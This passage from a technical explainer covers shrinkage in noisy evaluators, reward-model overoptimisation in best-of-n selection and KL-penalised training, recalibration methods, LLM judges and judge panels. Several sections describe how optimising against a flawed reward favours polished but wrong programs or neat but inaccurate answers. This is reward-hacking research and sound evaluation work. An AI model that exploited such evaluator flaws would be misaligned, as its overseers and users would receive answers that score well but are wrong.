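| 8 | 88% | 6.5 |
| 9 | 75% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 4.3 |
| 11 | 3% | 3.1 |

With enough samples, the top signal will be 11 or higher, and the answer that produced it will almost always be bad. An evaluator that reported the average true value for each signal would score a signal of 11 at 3.1. A random answer is worth 5 on average, so selecting by that evaluator's scores would avoid the problem.

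Gui and colleagues prove that with normal noise of this kind, as n grows, the true value of the selected answer approaches whichever value has the widest noise. This is because the width of the noise matters more for an extreme signal than the difference in true value. They simulated true values spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, with noise about seven times as wide for the worst answers as for the best. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 points at n = 512. The best possible answer is worth 1.73, so by then selection must have done worse than choosing at random, which averages 0. At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator's rank accuracy was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but quality still fell after n = 32. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not clearly fallen by n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually will.

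Failures like this were rare in a public dataset of answers with known correctness. Gui and colleagues paired 13 reward models with five benchmarks, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs with Starling-7B lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. The highly ranked wrong programs tended to look polished, and were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors.

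Rank accuracy was also poor in these six cases, between 0.39 and 0.54, so they don't show that a reward model can be good overall and bad only at the top. Rank accuracy and the tail measure were about equally good at predicting where limiting n would help. The results don't cover selection from more than 32 answers, where a rarer kind of error could start to matter.

Removing information from the evaluator doesn't necessarily produce this failure. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers to MATH-500 problems without seeing the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. But when Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder, accuracy didn't clearly fall, so the change of format probably contributed to the original failure.

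### Scaling laws for noisy preferences

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a developer can optimise against a learned reward before true quality suffers. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As the optimised model's KL divergence K from the original model grew, the gold reward first rose roughly with √K and then declined. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect.

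If the reward models had light tails, the decline is hard to explain with independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the models' errors depended on quality, so training for high errors also brought in undesirable features. They add that the original reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the missing dependence on data. They propose that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

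√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the prior mean. The developer can therefore gain only by finding the best of the compared responses, and the maximum of N normal draws grows roughly with √(log N). A larger KL budget is useful only until it allows the policy to pick out that response.

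The reward in their proof is the posterior mean given the comparisons. Its average under any policy equals the average gold reward, so optimising it too hard wastes effort but doesn't reduce quality. This accounts for a plateau, but the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw requires a learned reward that departs from the posterior mean.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of responses, which a gold model with 70 billion parameters had labeled. For each reward model, they chose the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. Without label noise, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain across dataset sizes. Returns diminish quickly under this law, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%, and doubling the data again raises it by less than 3%.

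The trend also held with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The fit was slightly looser, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation. The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of the changed labels were probably on close pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that training would still work if a third of all labels were flipped at random, which would also affect the clearest comparisons. A good fit means only that the curve kept its shape, and the peak gains could still have been lower.

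The experiments support the formula better than the explanation for it. The theory treats rewards as independent and represents generalisation only through the share of compared responses that suit a new prompt. But all the evaluation prompts were new, so the reward models must have generalised to responses outside the comparison data. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M also fitted the data almost equally well, with log M slightly better when the labels were noisy.

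### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Best-of-n selection ignores the size of reward gaps, but training with a KL penalty does not. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × exp(reward / β),

as Aouad and colleagues note in a slightly different notation. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling β. For example, if two responses are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 2, then at β = 1 the optimal policy chooses the better one 88% of the time. If noisy labels have compressed the gap to 1, the share falls to 73%, and setting β to 0.5 brings it back to 88%.

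If rewards under the original model are normally distributed, halving their scale with the KL penalty coefficient β fixed halves the gain in true value and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. A developer might conclude that training on the reward model can't improve the policy much, when the penalty is too strong for the scale of the rewards. Many training setups avoid this by adjusting β until the KL divergence reaches a target, which cancels any uniform shrinkage.

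No choice of β can correct uneven shrinkage. In the earlier example of raters who seldom checked facts, accuracy was worth 3 and neat layout 1, but the reward model learned values of 0.6 and 1.0. Suppose half of the original model's answers are accurate and half are neat, independently of each other. The last column of the table compares only accurate but messy answers with neat but wrong ones.

| Rewards and penalty | Accurate | Neat | Accurate but messy, rather than neat but wrong |
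| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards, β = 1 | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Learned rewards, β = 1 | 65% | 73% | 40% |
| Learned rewards, β = 0.2 | 95% | 99% | 12% |

Lowering β to 0.2 restores overall accuracy, but it also makes nearly every answer neat. When a response can't be both accurate and neat, for instance because of a length limit, the weaker penalty makes the policy more likely to produce a neat but inaccurate one. These figures follow from the formula for the best policy, and real training may stop well short of that policy.

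Uneven shrinkage can be the right result of training. If the developer wants the highest expected true reward after subtracting the penalty, the right reward for each response is its average true reward given everything the evaluator can observe. Reward gaps should then be smaller for essays that the reward model can't judge well, and the policy should change less on them. The reward for accuracy in the table, however, is compressed because the raters overlooked errors that mattered to the users, so the learned gap of 0.6 is too small even for a reward model that recognises every accurate answer.

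## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

A developer who finds shrinkage can either recalibrate the scores to the target population or undo the shrinkage. Recalibrating makes the true values of items with the same score average to that score. Undoing the shrinkage makes the scores of items with the same true value average to that value. If the signal is still noisy, one set of scores generally can't do both.

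Undoing shrinkage makes individual scores less accurate. In the running example (m = 5, t = s = 2), it returns the signal S and doubles the mean squared error from 2 to 4. In the Gaussian case, the unshrunk estimate's mean squared error is always 1/k times that of the shrunk estimate, or five times as large at k = 0.2.

For group averages, though, unshrunk scores can be more accurate. Suppose a new model's answers average 8, with the same spread and noise. The shrunken scores average 6.5, so the mean of n of them has an expected squared error of 2.25 + 2/n, compared with 8/n for the mean of n unshrunk scores. The shrunken scores are better with one or two answers and worse with three or more, because averaging more answers reduces the noise but leaves the 1.5-point bias unchanged.

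Recalibrating on the new model's own answers would also fix the average, but someone would have to label those answers. Undoing the shrinkage works on a new model without new labels, as long as answers of a given quality still produce the same signals. Recalibration therefore suits decisions about single items from a known population, such as whether an answer is good enough to publish. Undoing the shrinkage suits comparisons between groups and tests on items already known to be extreme.

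### Recalibrating on a labelled sample

The simplest method is linear regression. People rate a random sample from the target population, and the developer regresses their ratings on the scores, then replaces each score with its fitted value. For the mismatched population with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, this would cut the mean squared error from 3.5 to 0.8, the lowest possible.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a curve that never falls. The developer sorts the rated items by score and averages neighbouring ratings wherever they are out of order. If four answers, from lowest score to highest, have ratings of 3, 5, 4 and 8, the fitted values are 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 8, which have the same average as the ratings.

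This method can follow a bend in the relationship, such as one caused by a ceiling on the scale, but it needs more labels, produces ties and has no data to fit above the highest labelled score. It also can't reverse a ranking, so in the earlier example where signals of 11 came almost entirely from bad answers, it would flatten the top of the curve instead of bending it down.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested isotonic calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies, each a model with its own prompt and settings, answered the prompts, and one of them was deliberately unhelpful. A cheap LLM judge scored the answers, and GPT-5 labelled a small share of them in place of human raters. The study learned a calibration from one base policy and applied it to the judge's scores for the others. A two-stage version also used features such as response length,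 so a long and a short answer with the same judge score could get different calibrated scores.

The two-stage version ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time on average. With 5% of the base answers labelled, it reached 99% at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because four of the ten pairs formed by the five policies include the unhelpful policy, which is presumably easy to place last. A method that got those four right and guessed on the rest would score 70%.

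Nominal 95% intervals around the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for calibration error contained it about 95% of the time. With 5% of the data labelled, calibration error made up about 90% of the total variance, so extra labels would have reduced it far more than extra judged answers.

Before reusing a calibration on a new policy, Landesberg and Narayan label a few of the policy's answers and test whether the average label equals the average calibrated score. If the test fails, they either recalibrate or decline to report a value for that policy. Three policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because its labels averaged 0.31 below its calibrated scores. That gap is large, given that the paper's example of a policy's value is 0.72.

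This test checks only averages, so it can miss a wrong slope. The earlier population with the same mean as the training data but twice the spread would pass, although its reverse slope is 1.6. Since GPT-5 is itself an LLM judge, the study shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive one's verdicts, including any errors.

### Reweighting to a new prior

A developer who knows how the target distribution differs from the training distribution can recalibrate without new labels for individual items. In the Gaussian case, the developer undoes the old shrinkage and applies the right amount for the new population. In the running example, a score of 7 came from a signal of 9. For a population with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, the right factor is 0.2, so the new score is 8 + 0.2 × (9 − 8) = 8.2.

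For a judge that gives a probability to each grade, the developer multiplies each probability by that grade's share in the target population, divides by its share in the learned prior, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a judge whose learned prior has equal shares of grades 3, 4 and 5 gives those grades probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, for a mean of 4.3. If the target shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the probabilities become 46%, 35% and 19%, and the mean falls to 3.7.

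Alternatively, the developer can weight the training examples in the same way and refit the evaluator. This works badly when the training set has few examples of a grade that is common in the target population. If 10 of 1,000 training answers have the top grade and the target share is 30%, each of those 10 needs a weight of 30, and the weighted set is about as informative as 105 equally weighted examples. If a grade never occurs in training, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

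Both versions assume that answers of a given quality look the same to the evaluator in both populations. They also require the target shares, which usually come from a small rated sample.

Reweighting can fail badly for whole texts. Landesberg and Narayan tried to estimate each policy's quality by reweighting logged answers from another policy. Even with calibrated scores and stabilised weights, this method ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time. For policies that differed substantially from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the region typical of the policy being evaluated. Generating fresh answers and calibrating their scores avoids the problem.

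### Inverting the response to the truth

A developer can undo shrinkage by regressing the signal on the truth and inverting the fitted curve. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider calibrate jets this way and call it numerical inversion. As Gambhir and colleagues explain, the curve g(T) is the average signal at each true value T. Since the curve doesn't depend on how common each true value is, its inverse doesn't either.

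For a judge, the score takes the place of the signal. If the fitted line is P = a + kT, the corrected score is (P − a)/k. The slope k has to be estimated with the two-rater procedure, because an estimate from single ratings would be too small and would make the correction too strong.

Dividing a score by k also divides its noise by k, so at k = 0.2 a random error of 0.3 points becomes 1.5 points. At this k, a small error in estimating k also has a large effect. If the true factor is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.15, every corrected difference is a third too large.

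A bounded scale causes another problem. The judge in the earlier example reported any impression above 5 as 5, and its average score for answers worth 5 was 4.60, so the curve has no true value that matches a score of 5. Capping corrected scores at 5 brings back some of the shrinkage at the end of the scale. Numerical inversion also works best with a single input, and Gambhir and colleagues note that extensions with neural networks don't scale well to many inputs.

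### Maximum likelihood

The maximum-likelihood estimate is whichever true value would make the observed signal most probable, regardless of the prior. When the signal is normally distributed around the true value, this estimate is the signal itself.

A neural network can learn this estimate even if nobody can write down the probabilities. Gambhir and colleagues recommend a method that they call the Gaussian Ansatz. The network receives a signal x and a candidate true value T, and outputs a number f(x, T). Training maximises

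average of f over real pairs − log(average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs),

where a shuffled pair combines the signal from one example with the true value from another. At the maximum, f equals log[p(x | T)/p(x)] plus a constant. For a given signal, p(x) is fixed, so the T with the highest f is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The Gaussian Ansatz restricts f to a form from which the developer can read off both this estimate and its uncertainty after one training run.

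The method requires accurate true values in training, a response that stays the same between training and use, and training data that cover the whole range of interest. Even then, the estimate can be biased. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a signal equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T. The most likely T is then the signal itself, which averages only half the true T.

The harm from ignoring the prior is easy to see when there are few grades. Suppose again that 80% of answers deserve a 4 and 10% each deserve a 3 or a 5, and that a signal is four times as likely for an answer that deserves a 5 as for one that deserves a 3 or a 4. Maximum likelihood gives a 5, although the chance that the answer deserves a 5 is only 31%. That makes 5 a poor guess for an answer from this population, though it would be a good one if all three grades were equally common.

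### Estimating the clean inputs

When noisy inputs cause the shrinkage, a developer can also address it during training. LatentNN, the method that Ting proposes in his second paper, treats the clean version of every training input as an unknown and estimates it together with the network's weights. It minimises

Σ (label − f(clean input))² / σ_y² + Σ (observed input − clean input)² / σ_x²,

where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the noise in inputs and labels. The clean inputs start at their observed values. Training then moves them when doing so improves the predictions by more than it costs in the second term. A penalty on the network's weights, but not on the clean inputs, limits overfitting. In use, the network receives ordinary noisy inputs.

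Ting tested this on simulated data and synthetic stellar spectra.

| Test | Ordinary network's forward slope | LatentNN's forward slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input, noise equal to spread | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Three related inputs, noise equal to spread | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Spectrum with 3 readings, 10% noise | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spectrum with 10 readings, 10% noise | 0.5 | at least 0.95 |

Ting considers the correction reliable when the spread of the inputs is at least about twice the noise. Below that, results vary more between runs. In the test with one input, the standard deviation of the slope across runs rose from about 0.01 when the spread was ten times the noise to 0.09 when the two were equal. He also chose LatentNN's weight penalty by maximising the slope on validation data, which favours LatentNN on this measure. The advantage is probably not large, since varying the penalty across three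 orders of magnitude changed the slope by only about 4%.

Unlike a telescope's noise, which is usually known, the noise in a language model's activations has to be estimated. A developer could perhaps estimate σ_x from paraphrases, but an estimate that is too low leaves some shrinkage, and one that is too high can overcorrect. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 activation dimensions, there would also be about 33 million clean input values to estimate, so the developer would probably have to select dimensions first.

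LatentNN also assumes that the clean inputs determine the true value, but activations may lack part of the information about an answer's quality. If noise-free activations explained 70% of the variance in quality, a probe that learned the correct relationship from them would still have a forward slope of 0.7.

### Linear calibration and Tweedie's formula on poverty maps

Economists who use predictions as data have faced the same choice. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained a network to predict household wealth, on an index from 0 to 100, from satellite images of almost 69,000 survey locations in Africa. The predictions explained about 75% of the variance, with a forward slope of 0.79.

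Researchers want to use such maps to measure treatment effects, the average change that an intervention such as an aid project causes. If every prediction equals k times the true value T, plus a constant and unrelated noise, the estimated effect is k times the true one. With k = 0.79, a 10-point gain would look like 7.9 points. The linear correction subtracts the constant from each prediction and divides the result by k, with both the constant and k measured on held-out survey data.

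The other correction starts from Tweedie's formula, which dates from 1956. If a signal is the truth plus normal noise with variance s², then

E[T | S] = S + s² × (slope of log p(S)),

where p(S) is the density of the observed signals. This gives the best estimate without anyone having to specify the distribution of true values. With normal true values, the slope of log p(S) is −(S − m)/(t² + s²), and the formula turns into the familiar m + k(S − m). Tweedie's formula is thus a way to shrink, since it moves each estimate toward values where signals are more common.

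Pettersson and colleagues apply it to the predictions and divide the result by k, a form of recalibration that gives the average true wealth at each prediction. In their experiments, they set k to 1, so the printed formula should compress the predictions further. For calibrated predictions with a slope of 0.79, it would lower the slope to about 0.58. Yet they report that the slope for regional averages rose from 0.83 to 0.90 and the mean absolute error fell from 2.67 to 2.39. Subtracting the second term instead of adding it would produce this kind of improvement, and in the Gaussian case it would restore a slope of exactly 1. The experiments may have used that version, so the sign is worth checking before copying the printed formula.

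In simulations with known effects, regressing the estimated effects on the true ones gave a slope of 0.54 without correction, 1.01 with the linear correction and 0.995 with the Tweedie correction. Retraining the network with a loss that penalises the worst-predicted fifth of the wealth scale raised the slope only to 0.64. On the real survey data, that loss gave the predictions a slope of 0.99, but they then explained only 67% to 70% of the variance.

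The team also compared places that had received World Bank or Chinese aid with places that hadn't, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. The Tweedie correction lowered the mean absolute error of the estimated effects from 0.69 to 0.57 index points. But there was little shrinkage to remove. In the published results, the 29 effects average 11.7 points in the survey data and 11.6 in the uncorrected predictions. Dividing by 0.79 would have raised the average prediction to 14.6, about 25% above the survey average.

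These differences can't be mostly effects of aid, since some exceed 20 points on a 100-point index. They largely reflect where donors placed projects. The comparison therefore tests whether the map reproduces existing differences between places, which it does well. It gives little evidence of whether the map would detect a change in one place.

### When a judge compares two versions of a model

*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (Reich, 2026) raises that gap as an objection and names the poverty-map corrections. A prediction can keep different shares of three kinds of variation: stable differences between units, changes within a unit over time, and changes that the treatment causes. The estimated effect depends only on the third share. A model that predicts people's spending from where they live may be accurate overall and still show no effect from a cash transfer, because the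 recipients still live in the same place.

The overall slope is an average of the first two shares, weighted by how much variation each kind contributes. Most variation is usually between units, so correcting the overall compression can leave the effect badly compressed or exaggerate it.

The same problem arises when an LLM judge compares two versions of a model, with prompts in place of people. Suppose differences between prompts account for 90% of the variance in answer quality, and the judge's scores show these differences at 85% of their real size, because the lower quality of answers to hard questions is easy to detect. Differences between answers to the *same* prompt account for the other 10%, and the scores show them at 35% of their real size. The overall slope is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80. If the new version is one point better, its scores are only 0.35 points higher, and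 dividing by the overall slope raises this only to 0.44.

Reich's diagnostic is to regress the change in the prediction on the change in the truth for units measured twice. For a judge, the developer would have people rate two answers to each of many prompts, then regress the difference in judge scores on the difference in ratings. Rating error lowers the slope more here than in an ordinary regression. If the true differences have variance 1 and each rating has an error variance of 1, the difference between two ratings has an error variance of 2, so a perfect judge would have a slope of one third. The two-rater correction still works if it uses each rater's differences instead of single ratings.

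Reich recommends this slope for choosing between prediction models but is more cautious about dividing an estimated effect by it. Dividing assumes that the predictions reflect changes caused by a treatment as fully as they reflect ordinary changes over time. His evidence comes from simulations where he set the three shares independently, so the finding that overall compression hardly predicts compression of the effect follows from the design. The algebra holds regardless, but we don't know how much the shares differ in practice.

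For judges, the right correction probably depends on what changed between versions. The raters in the earlier reward-model example noticed layout at once but rarely checked facts. The scores of a judge with the same bias would reflect most of an improvement in layout but little of one in accuracy, so a slope measured on pairs that differ in layout would be the wrong correction for a version with fewer factual errors. It is safer to measure the slope on pairs that differ in the same way as the old and new versions, or to have people rate enough pairs to estimate the gap directly.

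### Shrinking the correction itself

A separate correction for each group or rater can rest on very few labels, and then the correction needs shrinking too. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for people who use a rating scale differently. The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations that participants rated from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, the method fits a line from a reward model's score to that person's ratings. It then moves the line's slope and offset toward the population's, giving the rater's own estimate the weight

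τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes (or offsets) across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The weight has the same form as k.

| Calibration | Typical error on held-out ratings | Change from one shared line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, shrunk toward the population | 23.33 | −8.58% |

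The error here is the root mean squared error. Most of the gain comes from having separate lines, and shrinking them lowers the error by a further 1.7%. The offsets still gave a gain when an ablation scrambled the reward scores, so part of the improvement comes just from learning who gives high ratings.

The reward model still ranked a 0.6834 share of pairs correctly after the correction, because a line with a positive slope keeps each rater's answers in the same order. A developer who judged the correction by ranking accuracy would see no benefit, and one who needs only the ranking has no reason to apply it.

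The correction lowered the error by 9.66% on a set of harm ratings but by only 1.21% on OASST2, a collection of rated chatbot conversations. When Raj trained reward models to predict the coherence of answers, the correction increased the error for two of three Llama models. It lowered the error for all three when they were trained to predict verbosity.

### Panels of judges

Adding more judges looks like a way to reduce noise at the source. If each judge's errors have variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of

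s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The first part doesn't get smaller as the panel grows. At ρ = 0.5, no panel can do better than two judges with independent errors. The table shows the best possible shrinkage factor for a panel in the running example.

| Judges | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

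Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, such as a preference for long answers or a common misconception. With pass/fail verdicts, if every judge accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, a majority vote will accept them too, however many judges there are.

Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove their shrinkage. If each judge keeps half of every true difference, so does the average of a hundred judges, even if their errors are independent. To benefit from the lower noise, the developer has to recalibrate the panel's average by multiplying its distance from the mean. For ten judges, the factor is 0.91/0.5 = 1.8 if their errors are independent and 1.3 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

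The error that judges share can be measured by correcting the judges' slopes, subtracting a human rating from each judge's score, and correlating the differences. Each judge should be compared with a different human rater, because a single rater's error would enter every difference and inflate the correlation. If that rater were as noisy as the judges, two judges with independent errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Using separate raters avoids this as long as the raters' own errors are independent.

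### Checking the result

The developer should test a correction on items that were not used to fit it, drawn at random from the population where the scores will be used. If several answers share a prompt, they should all go into the fitting set or all into the checking set. The table gives the results to expect in the running example, where both corrections work perfectly but are designed for different purposes.

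| Check | Recalibrated scores | Unshrunk scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward slope | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reverse slope | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average error in the tenth with the highest true values | −1.8 | 0 |
| Average error in the tenth with the highest scores | 0 | +2.5 |
| Mean squared error | 2 | 4 |

1. Write down the aim and the expected value of each slope before looking at the results. A forward slope of 0.5 is a failure for one column and a success for the other.
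2. Regress ratings on corrected scores to get the reverse slope, and compare the two averages. One rating per item is enough.
3. Have two people rate each item independently, and estimate the forward slope with the two-rater correction. For recalibrated scores it should equal the squared correlation between score and truth, and for unshrunk scores it should be 1.
4. Look at the ends of the scale separately, because a straight line can have the right slope and still miss them. To find the error among the best items, sort by the first rating and measure against the second. To find the error among the top-scoring items, sort by the corrected score. Random samples contain few extreme items, so the first of these checks may need extra ones.
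5. Compare the mean squared error with that of the original scores and that of a constant guess. An unshrunk score may lose to both and still be the right choice for comparing groups.
6. Repeat the checks within groups whose signals probably differ in noise, such as short and long answers, or common and rare languages.

The last step can uncover errors that cancel in the pooled data. For example, a judge might report its raw signal for equal numbers of mathematical answers (s = 1) and essays (s = 4) with the same true values. A single linear recalibration multiplies all distances from the mean by 0.32, which makes the pooled reverse slope exactly 1. But the reverse slope is 2.5 within the mathematical answers and 0.63 within the essays, so the recalibrated scores understate differences between mathematical answers and overstate differences between essays. Recalibrating each group separately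 fixes both slopes. For comparing the two groups, however, the raw signal is better here because its forward slope is 1 in each.

This step detects less in small groups. With a rating-error variance of 1, the 95% interval for the reverse slope of the recalibrated scores is about ±0.17 for 200 rated items and ±0.34 for 50, so a group of 50 with a slope of 0.75 may need no correction of its own. Raj's weighting gives a reasonable compromise between the group's estimate and the pooled one.
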